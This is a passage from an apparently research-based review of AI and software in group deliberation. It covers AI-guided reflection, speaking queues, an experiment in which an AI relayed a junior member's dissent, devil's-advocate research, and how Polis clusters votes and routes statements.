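Another approach keeps the AI out of the group conversation. Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, had 1,173 Americans prepare for a text discussion in groups of three. The topics were police use of live facial recognition, work requirements for Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), and ending federal funding for public broadcasting.

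Before the discussion, one group of participants spent seven minutes chatting with an AI that asked about their view, what they knew and what they only assumed, and how an opponent might reason. The AI had instructions to stay neutral and not to press anyone to change their mind. A second group answered the same questions alone in writing, and a third watched an unrelated video. Comparing the first two groups shows what the AI conversation adds beyond the questions.

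The researchers scored the discussions with the Discourse Quality Index, which gives higher scores when people give reasons, respect counterarguments and look for agreement. About 62 per cent of the groups that had prepared with the AI scored above the median group that had watched the video. Written reflection made no detectable difference. The AI mainly helped groups whose members disagreed at the start, while groups without opposing views did about equally well in all three conditions.

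Written reflection mainly raised the individual scores of people who were already among the best scorers, whereas reflection with the AI raised scores across the whole range. This suggests that a private conversation with an AI can help people who are less used to arguing their case, but the researchers did not test whether it gave them more influence.

The scoring also has a weakness, because the same model, Gemma, interviewed participants and later graded their discussions. People who had picked up its framing of an issue might have scored higher for that reason. Li and colleagues did check the grades against another model and against human judgments of 108 messages.

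Participants changed their opinions by about the same amount in all three conditions, but at different times. During preparation, 30 per cent of those who talked to the AI changed their rating of the policy, compared with 17 per cent of those who watched the video. Those who had talked to the AI then changed their opinions less during the group discussion. Talking to the AI may have made them less dependent on what their group thought, or they may have met the main arguments earlier. The direction of change did not differ between conditions, which is some evidence that the AI was not steering participants.

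### A queue in place of a facilitator

Software can also divide speaking time without commenting on the topic. The Stanford Online Deliberation Platform does this for video discussions, usually among 8 to 15 people. More than 30,000 people used it between 2018 and 2025, according to Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong (2026) in *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation*.

Participants click a button when they want to speak. Each turn lasts up to 45 seconds, and anyone who asks to speak in the meantime joins a queue that everybody can see. People can interrupt for 15 seconds, which pauses the speaker's clock, but must then wait 15 seconds before interrupting again. If someone has been silent for about three minutes, the platform sends them a private message encouraging them to speak. Some of these messages suggest whichever argument on the agenda the group has discussed least. The group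 can vote to move on to the next topic, and the software moves the group on if the discussion runs far over time.

These rules limit how long a person can speak at once but not how often. Someone who clicks the button after every turn will speak far more than someone who rarely does. The developers tried a weighted queue that was slightly more equitable, but chose the simple one because participants could see how it worked.

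The platform uses AI to transcribe speech, flag abuse and keep track of which arguments have come up. It never summarizes people's views, so it can't give one person's suggestion extra weight, as the charity facilitators may have done. The organizers still have influence, because they choose the arguments on the agenda.

Gelauff and colleagues cite a Finnish trial that randomly assigned people to meet in person with a human moderator, by video with a human moderator, or on the platform without one. Opinions shifted by similar amounts in all three groups, and an audio-only trial in Nepal mostly confirmed this. The platform can replace human moderators without much effect on how opinions change, but similar shifts in opinion do not show that people spoke equally.

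### People who stay away

Even a fair facilitator can't help people who refuse to join the discussion. For *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (2025), Andreas Jungherr and Adrian Rauchfleisch described a deliberation to 1,850 people in Germany, varying whether AI or humans would handle tasks such as moderation. People who were told AI would handle these tasks were less willing to take part and expected the discussion to be worse.

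The reluctance was stronger among people who saw AI as risky, and weaker among those who thought it benefits society or who attributed human qualities to it. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch warn of a new divide in participation, based on attitudes to AI rather than education or other demographics. They asked what people would be willing to do, and actual attendance could differ. Still, the preference for facilitators in the charity experiments is weak evidence about the wider public, because those participants had signed up for online studies. The divide would matter most in a consultation about AI, because the people most worried about the technology might not take part.

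### Does equal airtime mean equal influence?

In another of the published charity chats, Elephant wanted to give 70 per cent to a charity that houses orphans. Gorilla replied with a long, polished argument for a 40/30/30 split, and Tiger sided with Gorilla. Elephant asked whether they should go with 40 per cent. The facilitator, Claude 4.5 Haiku, then described Gorilla's split as balanced and asked Elephant to confirm the change, which Elephant did.

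Elephant sent five messages and the other two sent three each, yet the group adopted Gorilla's proposal in full. Message counts varied less than the average for groups with that facilitator, so this would count as one of the more equal conversations. We also can't tell from the transcript whether Elephant was persuaded or only complied.

Counting words would have identified Gorilla as the dominant member, but it is not enough in general. In the hiring experiment, the AI changed the groups' decisions while inequality in the number of words stayed the same. In the city experiment, the AI got quiet members to engage more, but the decisions did not improve. Unequal airtime can also be justified, since the only member who knows an important fact may need to speak for longer.

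Airtime still shows who had a chance to influence the group. Someone who never speaks can hardly persuade anyone, and in Becker's experiment the most talkative member often steered the group without knowing more than the others. Very unequal airtime is therefore a reasonable warning sign. Equal airtime is much weaker evidence of fairness, because it shows only that everyone spoke. If each member of the invented charity committee had spoken for six minutes, the others could still have deferred to the surgeon and the lawyer and voted to give the hospital £8,000.

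A better measure would use the private answers people give before they talk. Researchers could calculate how far the rest of the group moved towards each member's first answer, then check whether it moved further towards members with higher status. The charity experiments collected these answers, but the pseudonyms kept status out of the conversations. Records from the Stanford platform are more promising. Kim (2025), in *Do the More Advantaged Dominate Deliberation?*, used them to study social advantage in 9,810 speeches by 664 participants. *Beyond Polarization* links 6,232 statements from 116 groups to participant surveys, and finds that the support people express in discussion strongly predicts later opinions. Combining the two approaches would show whether a group gives an argument more weight when it comes from someone with higher status.

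## An AI that voices a junior member's dissent

In the experiments with AI facilitators, the group members were strangers of equal standing. Lee and colleagues (2026) created a status difference to test whether an AI could help the member with the least power. They divided 96 Koreans into 24 groups of four and randomly chose one person in each group to be the junior, with the other three as seniors. Each message in the group chat showed its writer's rank.

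### Three seniors, one junior and a bonus

In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025), the seniors had some control over the junior's pay. Seniors expected a gift card worth 20,000 won (about $14), and juniors expected one worth 15,000. After the discussions, the seniors would assess the junior's attitude and contribution and decide whether to add another 5,000. In the end, everyone received 20,000.

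Each group chatted for 20 minutes about which employee to promote and another 20 about which contractor to hire. Both decisions had a safe option, a bold but unproven one, and an unattractive compromise. The seniors' instructions stressed the company's long-term stability, while the junior was told to prove their worth with ambitious choices. When participants later rated the options from 1 to 7, seniors gave the safe ones 5.3 and 5.9 on average, and juniors gave the bold ones 6.0 and 5.0. The junior therefore faced three seniors who preferred a different option and could withhold a quarter of the full payment, which is a strong reason to comply.

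### Counterarguments and relayed messages

Every group made one decision without AI and the other with one of two AI designs, so 12 groups tried each design. In the counterargument design, GPT-4o joined the chat after about every eight messages:

1. The model summarizes the position that at least two of the four members share.
2. It writes a reply that starts by agreeing with the others and then gently questions their position.
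3. A program compares the reply with earlier ones, to avoid repetition.
4. The reply appears in the chat, labelled as coming from an AI.

The relay design also let the junior member message the AI privately. If the junior had sent a message, the AI reworded it as its own opinion and posted it at its next turn. Otherwise, it posted a counterargument as usual. Only the junior knew about the relay. Lee and colleagues kept the regular counterarguments to disguise the relayed messages, because an ordinary anonymous suggestion box would have revealed that somebody in the group disagreed.

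Before testing the relay, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) expected it to dampen the effect of rank. In *Amplifying Minority Voices*, they argued that it would remove signs of identity that can trigger judgments based on status. They also expected juniors to feel safer because they would not have to confront the seniors themselves.

### Juniors felt worse with the relay

These are the juniors' average answers on a scale from 1 to 7, along with how much they wrote:

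| | No AI | Counterarguments | Relay and counterarguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfortable expressing opinions | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Felt marginalized | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Satisfied with the process | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |
| Satisfied with the outcome | 3.83 | 5.08 | 3.25 |
| Felt they influenced the outcome | 3.54 | 4.08 | 2.42 |
| Messages sent | 15.0 | 13.5 | 15.2 |
| Characters typed | 578 | 535 | 709 |

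Lee and colleagues use the first row to measure psychological safety, the sense that one can speak up without being punished for it. Compared with no AI, the relay made juniors feel significantly less safe, more marginalized, less satisfied and less influential. With counterarguments alone, juniors felt less marginalized and more satisfied, but their safety and felt influence did not change significantly. The seniors' ratings changed little under either design.

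Group decisions followed the seniors' preference about 80 per cent of the time. Lee and colleagues do not give a separate figure for each design, and with only 12 decisions per design a modest effect would have been hard to detect anyway. In the remaining 20 per cent, groups may have chosen the compromise rather than the junior's preference.

The higher satisfaction with counterarguments is therefore hard to interpret. Juniors were happier with decisions that still mostly went against them, perhaps because they thought they had received a fairer hearing. But the laundering claim also predicts that AI will make people more content while influence stays as unequal as before.

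The researchers overstate the evidence that the relay increased juniors' participation. Juniors sent no more messages than before. They typed more, but the increase was not significant after correcting for multiple tests. The count of typed text may also include private messages to the AI, in which case the group never saw some of the extra text in the juniors' own words.

### An argument the seniors could ignore

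Interviews after the experiment suggest why the relay failed. One senior said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." One junior had expected opinions to get more recognition if the AI put them forward, and felt intimidated when they did not. Juniors could see the seniors passing over their arguments, but could not defend them as their own without losing their anonymity.

Seniors also ignored the AI in groups where it offered only counterarguments. One senior found it useful at first for prompting thought but paid less attention as the discussion went on. Ignoring a relayed message, however, meant rejecting the junior member it came from rather than only the software.

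This explanation is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it. Lee and colleagues do not report how many messages juniors relayed or how often seniors replied to those messages. They also illustrate juniors' frustration with the relay by quoting someone who thought it was better to decide without AI if the outcome is the same. An almost identical remark appears in *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking*, where none of the groups had a relay, so the person quoted had probably never used one.

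Other research is mixed on whether people discount arguments from an AI. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, had 1,601 Americans read an AI-written argument for a policy. The argument was labeled as the work of an expert AI model, labeled as the work of a human policy expert, or left unlabeled. On average, support for the policy rose by 9.7 points out of 100. Nearly everyone who saw the AI label believed it, but it did not significantly change how much their support shifted. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, concludes that readers often find arguments less persuasive when they are labeled as AI-generated, though not in every study.

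Gallegos and colleagues chose policies on which few people had firm opinions, and their participants read alone. The seniors, by contrast, had a position to defend, two allies and authority over the only dissenter. They also had little social reason to answer the AI, because ignoring a chatbot's question usually isn't rude the way ignoring a colleague's is. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) notes that people generally feel less pressure to fit in with others who are not human.

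The AI's position as a lone outsider may have mattered too. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) formed groups of 24 in which people and AI agents tried to settle on a common description of an abstract shape. Over 40 rounds, each member exchanged descriptions with random partners, without knowing who was human. When at most half of the members were AI agents, people said they were less willing to adopt a description if they thought it came from an AI. This reluctance disappeared when AI agents made up three quarters of the group, although that group had only six people. People were guessing which partners were AI, so some may have guessed "AI" because they disliked the description.

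The seniors may also have ignored the AI because of how it argued. Its instructions were to question whatever most members currently thought, so its position changed whenever theirs did. Seniors noticed this, and some came to see the AI as contrarian. A person who objected to everything would probably have lost the seniors' attention too. When the AI relayed the junior's real objections, seniors had no way to tell them apart from its automatic ones.

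A better test would post the same argument under different labels, such as "AI", "a group member" and "junior". Lee and colleagues suggest comparing human and AI labels, and report that several participants thought they might have paid more attention to messages framed as human. If the AI label caused the problem, seniors should respond more to an unnamed group member than to an AI. If the arguments were weak or badly timed, the label should make little difference.

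### Workload, small numbers and role-play

The relay also gave juniors more to do. They had to read the task, follow the chat, decide what to say openly and what to send privately, and wait for the AI's next turn. One junior complained that the eight-message wait made it hard to give an opinion at the right time. Juniors' average rating of time pressure was 3.9 without AI, 4.5 with counterarguments and 4.9 with the relay. Workload could explain some of the dissatisfaction. It is a weaker explanation for feeling marginalized, and juniors rated both AI designs equally mentally demanding, at 4.67.

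With only 12 juniors per design, a few unhappy people could shift an average considerably. The statistical model also assumes that juniors' and seniors' ratings are equally variable, but juniors' ratings varied about twice as much, so the model probably makes the results for juniors look more certain than they are. Most of the ratings point the same way, but this is only limited reassurance because they all come from the same 12 people.

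The earlier paper evidently describes the same 12 counterargument groups as the 2026 article, since their average ratings match to two decimal places, so it is not an independent test. It does add that juniors in these groups rated their safety at 3.67 without AI. Since the average for all 24 juniors was 4.25, those in the relay groups must have averaged about 4.83 without AI.

Safety therefore rose slightly with counterarguments, from 3.67 to 4.08, but the rise was not significant. With the relay, it fell from about 4.83 to 3.17, a larger fall than the table suggests. Some of that fall may be chance, since a group that happens to start unusually high tends to drop back towards the average. But that would bring the juniors back to around 4.25, and they ended more than a point below it.

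Role-play and the Korean setting were the same for both designs, so they can't easily explain why one did worse, but they could affect the size of the difference. Lee and colleagues mention that their participants may reflect a culture that values the group highly and accepts large differences in power. A relay might be unnecessary in a workplace where juniors routinely contradict their managers.

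Role-play probably matters more. The juniors were defending a preference the researchers had given them, and the most they could lose was 5,000 won. An employee who fears losing a job has much more to gain from protection and might accept being ignored in exchange for it. But that employee might also care far more about the argument and be more hurt when it is dismissed. The experiment therefore shows that a relay can backfire when dissenters have little to lose, but it is weaker evidence about situations where dissent is dangerous.

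### Authentic and assigned dissent

Groups have long tried to encourage disagreement by appointing a devil's advocate, someone assigned to argue against the prevailing view. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth has tested whether this works as well as real disagreement. In one experiment, which Nemeth describes in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), participants considered how much compensation to award in a legal case. Each participant read arguments that seemed to come from three other people but had been written in advance. Two of the three agreed with the participant that the award should be low.

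In some versions, the third person argued for a high award. Some participants believed this was the person's true opinion, while others knew the experimenter had asked the person to play devil's advocate. Although the arguments were identical, participants who faced a devil's advocate mostly thought of further support for the view they already held instead of considering alternatives.

Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, found that an authentic dissenter led people to produce more and better solutions than a devil's advocate did. This was true whether the group knew that the advocate agreed with the assigned position, knew that the advocate disagreed with it, or didn't know the advocate's opinion.

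This research gives a second reason for the relay's failure. The junior preferred a different option and had a stake in the decision, but the relay hid this and presented the junior's arguments as those of a machine assigned to disagree. According to *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026), human devil's advocates can struggle to argue for things they don't believe, which makes their arguments superficial. An AI can argue fluently for any position, so listeners can't infer from its arguments what anyone believes.

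The relay also hid the junior's persistence. In The Waiter's Pad's *Charlan Nemeth* (2018), notes on an interview, Nemeth says that dissenters must be "consistent over time" to have an impact. A junior who openly argued three times for the same candidate would have shown that consistency, but seniors couldn't see that one person was behind three relayed messages mixed with the AI's changing counterarguments.

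Dissent can also help in a way that depends less on conviction. In *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, an interview in Behavioral Scientist, Nemeth explains that a majority gets its power from unanimity, and that a single challenger frees others to disagree even if the challenger is wrong. The classic evidence comes from Asch's line-matching experiments. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) reports that in his 1951 study, conformity fell from about 32 per cent to 5.5 per cent once one other person broke with the majority.

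The AI's counterarguments may have made juniors feel less alone in disagreeing. One junior said the AI's dissent made them feel they weren't the only one who stood out. That would explain why counterarguments made juniors feel less marginalized even though they rarely changed a decision. Still, the juniors did not speak up more often or report feeling significantly safer, so the effect was weaker than the one Asch found.

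### When AI did change decisions

Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, tested an AI devil's advocate on groups predicting risks. According to *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration*, the devil's advocate could improve the groups' decisions under the right conditions.

AI support improved decisions in the hiring experiment by Córdova and colleagues, and most participants who had it saw at least one objection from the AI. But the AI also helped in other ways, so the improvement can't be credited to its objections alone. Groups with a shared AI also revealed more of the facts about the best candidate that only one member knew, 2.3 on average compared with 1.7 without AI.

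Those groups had no senior or junior members, and their task had a correct answer. When listeners can check a claim, it doesn't matter much who makes it. Suppose the nursery assistant on the charity committee tells an AI privately that the food bank will run out of money in March. If the AI passes this on, the surgeon can look at the accounts. If the message is instead that a charity should help its neighbours first, the surgeon can't check it, but may give it more weight after learning that a colleague who works with local families believes it strongly.

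A relay may therefore work better for facts than for judgments. An experiment could test this by giving the junior the one fact that shows which option is best, then comparing the outcomes when the junior states it openly and when an AI does. No such experiment has combined a real status difference with a task that has a correct answer.

### Protection and ownership

Senior members can't punish a dissenter they can't identify. But an anonymous dissenter also gets no credit if the argument proves right, and the argument loses the force it would have if a known person stood by it. In *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, Lee and Lee (2026) conclude that hiding who spoke and letting people speak authentically are separate aims, and that designers often confuse them.

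Credit may matter most over a career, since a junior who is repeatedly right can gain status and need less protection later. But this benefit may be limited, as Nemeth warns that people won't think better of someone for dissenting. Responsibility is also a problem, and one junior wondered who would be accountable if the AI's words changed the decision. Another said the AI had made an idea sound too formal, and that they would have put it differently.

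The relay also misleads anyone who reads the discussion later. They would see three seniors overrule a chatbot, when the seniors had overruled a colleague. This is close to laundering, although here the AI hides a weak member's lack of influence instead of a strong member's power. The earlier anonymity experiments also concealed who was speaking, but they didn't attribute a person's opinion to a machine.

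Lee and colleagues suggest letting juniors preview and edit the AI's wording and choose when it appears, which would give them back some control. They also suggest requiring the group to reply to each counterargument before voting, so that ignoring one takes at least a little effort. They advise against mixing relayed messages with the AI's own arguments unless tests in the intended setting show that people feel safer and keep a sense of ownership.

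The tool could instead label the message as coming from an unnamed member of the group. Seniors might take it more seriously, and the record would show that a person disagreed. This could work in a department of fifty people, but in a group with three seniors who agree and one junior who doesn't, everyone would know who wrote it.

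## Polis: mapping agreement from votes on short statements

Hiding a dissenter's identity is hard in a group of four but much easier among several hundred people. Polis, an open-source web application from 2012, works at that scale. Participants vote on one another's short statements, and the software uses machine learning to sort voters into opinion groups and find statements that all the groups support. It does not process language, so no model can give extra weight to a fluent writer's submission or rewrite one person's view as the group's.

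### From votes to a map of opinion

Suppose the charity wants to know how its 1,000 supporters would spend its money. The convener writes a short description of the topic and some opening statements, called seeds, such as "The food bank should get more than the hospital." Each supporter sees one statement at a time and clicks agree, disagree or pass, stopping whenever they like. In a box below the statement, they can also add their own, of up to 140 characters, for others to vote on. They can't reply to other people's statements.

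According to Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, the software records votes in a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement, using +1 for agree, −1 for disagree and 0 for pass. Most people see only some of the statements, so the software fills each gap with the average vote on that statement. If 60 people agreed with the food bank statement and 40 disagreed, the software enters +0.2 for everyone who never saw it. It leaves out people who voted on fewer than seven statements.

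With 100 statements, each person's opinions are a list of 100 numbers. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical technique, finds the two combinations of statements that capture the most difference between people, and the software uses these to place everyone on a two-dimensional map. The software fills in missing votes with the average vote on each statement, so people who voted on few statements would bunch in the middle. To correct for this, it multiplies each person's distance from the centre by √(C/Cₚ), where C is the number of statements and Cₚ is the number that person voted on. Someone who voted on 25 of 100 statements is therefore placed twice as far from the centre as they would be without the correction.

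Finally, a clustering method called k-means sorts people who are close together on the map into opinion groups. The software tries two to five groups and picks the number that separates people most cleanly. The convener gets a report of the statements that distinguish each group and those with broad support. The report can rank the broadly supported statements by group-aware consensus, a score that is high only when every group tends to agree.

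### Which status cues disappear

Voters see a statement without its author's name, job or face. The length limit stops articulate people from gaining an advantage by writing more, as they might with the Habermas Machine. Every vote counts equally.

The lack of replies matters just as much, because nobody can interrupt, insist on the last word or gather a following in a long thread. In MIT Technology Review's *The simple but ingenious system Taiwan uses to crowdsource its laws* (2018), Audrey Tang, an activist and programmer who became Taiwan's digital minister, argues that trolls lose much of their motivation when they can't reply to people. Moral grandstanding should also become less attractive, because speakers can't attack a named opponent or collect admiration under their own name.

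But participants also can't ask what a statement means or explain why they reject it. Moats and Tseng, in *Sorting a Public?*, point out that votes are ambiguous. People may click "disagree" because they think a statement is false or because they think it is beside the point. Moats and Tseng also found that people still answered one another by submitting waves of statements praising the ride-hailing company Uber, then waves criticizing it.

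Some social cues can remain. Tang has said that people in Taiwan's 2015 consultation on Uber could see where their friends and family stood. Participants could log in through Facebook or Twitter, and a promotional image of the interface shows profile pictures on the opinion map. A taxi driver's cousin might therefore hesitate before voting for Uber, even though nobody could see who had written which statement. Conveners can turn the map off, but Small and colleagues knew of no study that had measured how seeing it affects people's votes.

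### Ride-hailing in Taiwan

The Uber consultation was an early test of vTaiwan, a process for discussing proposed laws. Volunteers from g0v, a civic technology community, built vTaiwan at the government's invitation after student-led protesters occupied government buildings in 2014 over a trade agreement with China. The consultation was about whether UberX, which used drivers without professional licences, should have to follow the same laws as taxis.

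Over about a month, 1,737 people cast 47,539 votes on 196 statements. Only about 100 people wrote those statements, according to Small and colleagues. Moderators removed some statements and the software dropped people with too few votes, which left 98 statements and 1,238 people. These people fell into two groups, one favourable to Uber and one opposed.

Both groups nevertheless supported statements about passenger safety, liability insurance and fair regulation. MIT Technology Review counts seven statements with almost universal approval. One, that the government should set up a fair regulatory regime, is bland, since hardly anyone would want an unfair one. Others proposed specific policies, such as registering private passenger vehicles or letting a driver work for several fleets.

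The software still sorted people into the same two groups at the end, so the magazine's account that consensus replaced the divide between them is too strong. Participants had found statements that both groups could accept, but they still disagreed about Uber itself. For example, the group opposed to Uber rejected the statement that taxi drivers have bad manners, but did not dispute that taxi service could improve. People normally vote on a statement only once, so the votes cannot show whether anyone changed their mind.

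The votes set the agenda for a negotiation but did not decide the law. Tang took the shared statements into face-to-face talks with Uber, taxi drivers and experts. According to g0v's *vTaiwan project (info) page*, the administration pledged to put all of these statements into a new regulation, but nothing obliged it to. A later administration could also drop a proposal, as happened with a draft bill from a vTaiwan consultation on online alcohol sales, which the next administration withdrew along with every other pending bill.

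Stakeholders also kept their power outside the process. The consensus was that Uber had to pay taxes, display its registration and provide insurance, and Tang later said that UberX had not met these conditions. Taiwan's roughly 80,000 taxi drivers were a powerful lobby, according to the Global Taiwan Institute (2017), and held street protests against the company in August 2016. That December the legislature raised the maximum fine for illegal passenger transport from NT$150,000 to NT$25 million, or about $780,000, as Fortune (2016) reported. Uber stopped its service for two months in early 2017 and returned after talks with the authorities. Tang has said that it now operates as a registered taxi fleet, while ordinary taxis no longer have to be yellow and may charge more at busy times.

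The result resembles what participants had agreed on, so the consultation may well have influenced it. But fines, protests and private talks came in between, and a large company or an organized trade has more influence in those than an individual voter.

### Who votes and who writes

The Uber case is the most famous use of Polis, but it is only one conversation. Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, searched the web for published Polis data, found 271 usable sets, and analysed the 119 conversations that had at least 100 voters and a clear period of activity. These conversations contain 6.9 million votes in total, but they are not a random sample, since one Slovak organization ran 22 of them and those whose conveners keep the data private are missing.

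The typical participant voted on 28 statements in about four minutes. Only 8.5 per cent came back for a second session, although the software recognizes people by their browser cookies and may have missed others who returned. A small minority, 15.8 per cent, wrote statements, and they supplied most of what everyone else voted on. At least a quarter of participants cast six votes or fewer in their first session, so most of them would have fallen short of the seven-vote minimum and had no effect on the opinion groups.

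Gelauff found two kinds of conversation. In some, the convener let few new statements through, and the typical participant voted on 93 per cent of those available. In the others, new statements kept arriving, and the typical participant voted on only 15 per cent. People spent a little under four minutes on both kinds, but cast 33 votes when there were fewer statements and 27 when there were more. Perhaps being close to the end encourages people to finish, though the conversations also differed in topic and audience, and nobody assigned people to one kind or the other.

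If conveners admit few statements, everyone judges the same ones, but participants have little say over what those are. Admitting many gives participants more control of the agenda, but averages then fill about 85 per cent of a typical person's row in the table, so much of that person's position on the map is an estimate.

Voters also took about 10 per cent longer over a statement when they voted against the majority than when they voted with it. The simpler explanation is that most statements win majority support, so a minority vote is usually a "disagree", and rejecting a statement may take more thought than accepting it. Another possibility is that people hesitate to stand out even when they vote alone.

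None of this shows whether high-status people have more influence in Polis than others. The Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, thinks educated and technically skilled people have an advantage in vTaiwan, which is plausible for any online tool. Researchers could test this, because conveners often include statements such as "I am a taxi driver" to learn who is taking part. Similar statements about education would show whether graduates write more of the statements and whether conveners accept theirs more often.

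### What the convener adds and removes

Before voting began, conveners in the 119 conversations wrote a median of 23 statements. These made up 17.6 per cent of all statements by the time the median conversation closed. They matter more than that share suggests, because conveners can show their own statements first, and 23 statements would take up most of a typical visit of 28 votes.

Most voters agreed with 70 per cent of the conveners' opening statements and 84 per cent of the approved statements that participants wrote. The lower figure for opening statements may mean that conveners deliberately raised disputed points. If so, they also decided which disputes the map would show. In the Uber case, the moderator's opening statements covered insurance, tax and registration, the subjects on which consensus later emerged. Participants voted freely on these statements, but they did not raise all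 of the subjects themselves.

Conveners also decide which of the participants' statements others see. About half of the conversations used strict moderation, which hides each statement until the convener accepts it. In the rest, new statements appeared immediately and the convener could remove them later. Either way, participants never learn whether the convener rejected their statement.

Conveners rejected about 45 per cent of the 37,366 statements that participants submitted in the 112 conversations Gelauff could classify by type. A few very large conversations account for many of these rejections. The median rejection rate was 14 per cent in conversations that people could finish and 30 per cent in open-ended ones.

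Many rejections are reasonable. The University of Melbourne's *Polis conversation moderation* lists grounds such as hate speech, private information, advertising and duplication. It also lists factual claims that are hard to verify, so a moderator might reject the nursery assistant's warning that the food bank will run out of money in March, even though the warning could be the most useful contribution anyone makes.

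Gelauff compared 1,212 rejected statements that had already received at least ten votes with accepted statements from the same conversations. The rejected statements got 9 percentage points less agreement, mainly because more people passed on them. Disagreement was not significantly higher, which suggests that conveners were mostly removing unclear or irrelevant statements rather than suppressing unpopular opinions. However, the comparison can't include statements that conveners rejected before anyone voted, when suppressing them would be easiest.

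Rewording is harder to detect than rejection. Conveners cannot edit a statement, so to reword one they have to reject it and submit a new version under their own account. Conveners added statements after voting had begun in 61 per cent of conversations, and 9.8 per cent of these additions were near-copies of something a participant had already written. Only 0.2 per cent resembled something a participant wrote afterwards, so coincidence can't explain the difference.

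Moats and Tseng found examples in the Uber consultation. One statement called for the government to control the individual profiles of all drivers. Less than half an hour later, a version appeared that applied only to Uber drivers. They interpret this as a clarification by the moderator, but it also narrowed the demand to one company. The moderator also deleted several long complaints that the ministry was letting an illegal business operate. A short statement, which the moderator probably wrote to replace them, called for Uber's suspension and added that citizens did not have to give their opinions on the matter. It received more negative votes than any other statement. The original complaints might have received fewer.

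Small and colleagues acknowledge that Polis relies on "benevolent moderators". They aimed to move control of the agenda from the people who run a survey to those who answer it. Polis does this more than a fixed questionnaire does, but the convener can still veto any statement.

### How the software chooses the next statement

When there are more statements than people have time for, somebody or something has to choose which ones they see. Polis does this with a formula. Let S be the number of votes on a statement, A the number who agreed and P the number who passed. The software first calculates

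a = (A + 1) / (S + 2) and p = (P + 1) / (S + 2),

which are cautious estimates of how likely people are to agree or pass. It then calculates

priority = [a × (1 − p) × (1 + E) × (1 + 8 × 2^(−S/5))]².

E, for extremity, measures how strongly a statement separates people on the map. The last term inside the brackets gives new statements a boost, which starts at 9 and falls to 3 after ten votes. A statement's chance of appearing next is proportional to its priority.

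Suppose ten people have voted on each of several statements, and all the statements have an extremity of 1. Their priorities are:

| Votes so far | Priority |
|---|---|
| 10 agree | 25.4 |
| 8 agree, 2 disagree | 17.0 |
| 5 agree, 5 disagree | 7.6 |
| 2 agree, 8 disagree | 1.9 |
| 10 disagree | 0.21 |
| 10 pass | 0.002 |
| No votes yet | 20.3 |

For a statement that everyone accepts, a is 11/12, and for one that everyone rejects, it is 1/12. All the other terms are equal, so the first statement has 121 (11 squared) times the priority of the second. Gelauff calculates that the ratio is 961 after 30 votes.

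The rule saves people time by showing them fewer statements that everyone rejects, but it also lowers the priority of statements with real minority support. In the table, a statement that two people in ten support has a ninth of the priority of one that eight in ten support. The two would have equal priority only if the first statement's value of 1 + E were three times as large as the second's. That is possible if its supporters form a distinct group on the map, but not if they are scattered. Fewer of a low-priority statement's potential supporters ever see it, though the low priority doesn't change the percentage of voters who agree with it.

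Passing has an even stronger effect than disagreeing. If the first few people pass on a statement because they don't understand it, others may rarely see it. The Computational Democracy Project, the non-profit behind Polis, mentions in *Comment Routing* a debate about whether this penalizes experts who use technical language. It might also penalize someone who raises a problem few others have experienced.

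The Computational Democracy Project's public explanations of the rule are inconsistent. *Comment Routing* lists a statement's potential to build consensus as a reason to show it sooner, but the project's FAQ says the system prioritizes divisive statements because consensus statements reveal less about the groups. The formula includes both effects, but someone who read only the FAQ would not expect agreement to raise a statement's priority.

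Polis gave every statement the same priority until January 2018, so the formula did not affect the Uber consultation. A bug made priorities equal again between March 2025 and July 2026. Gelauff suggests comparing conversations from that period with others, which could show whether the formula helps explain why participants' statements get so much agreement.

Polis automatically records an "agree" vote from anyone who submits a statement, on the assumption that they agree with it. But someone might submit an opposing view to see how others respond. To estimate how often this happens, Gelauff predicted submitters' votes on their own statements from how they had voted on earlier statements and how other people's votes on the earlier statements related to their votes on the submitted one. This was possible for about half of the 14,105 submissions in the analysis, and in 18.5 per cent of those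 the prediction was disagreement. Some of these predictions are surely wrong, so the figure is not a count of errors. A mistaken vote matters little once a statement has hundreds of votes, but among the first few it can affect how many people see the statement next.

### Why most reports show two groups

Conveners and journalists often present the opinion groups as the main discovery of a Polis conversation. The software always sorts participants into two to five groups, so even a public that largely agrees will appear divided. Of the 114 reports for which Gelauff had a figure, 85 (74.6 per cent) showed two groups.

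The number of groups partly depends on the order in which votes arrive. The software recalculates the map as people vote, and each calculation starts from the result of the previous one. The number of groups changes only if a new number comes out best at least four times in a row. This keeps the display from jumping around, but the same votes in a different order could produce different groups. Gelauff recalculated the number from the final votes alone, using the software's own limits:

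| Opinion groups | Conversations, as reported | Conversations, recalculated |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 85 | 70 |
| 3 | 20 | 15 |
| 4 | 6 | 15 |
| 5 | 3 | 12 |

The two methods found the same number of groups in 70 of the 112 conversations for which both figures existed. The recalculation found more groups in 33 conversations and fewer in 9. Gelauff does not argue that the new numbers are more correct. But when a convener announces that the public has split into two camps, that number may depend as much on how the calculation proceeded as on the public's views.

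The map of the Uber consultation left out over 70 per cent of the variation in votes. Its horizontal axis, which ran from support for Uber to opposition, captured 22 per cent, and its vertical axis captured another 6.2 per cent. On the published plot, participants look more like a single spectrum than two separate clusters.

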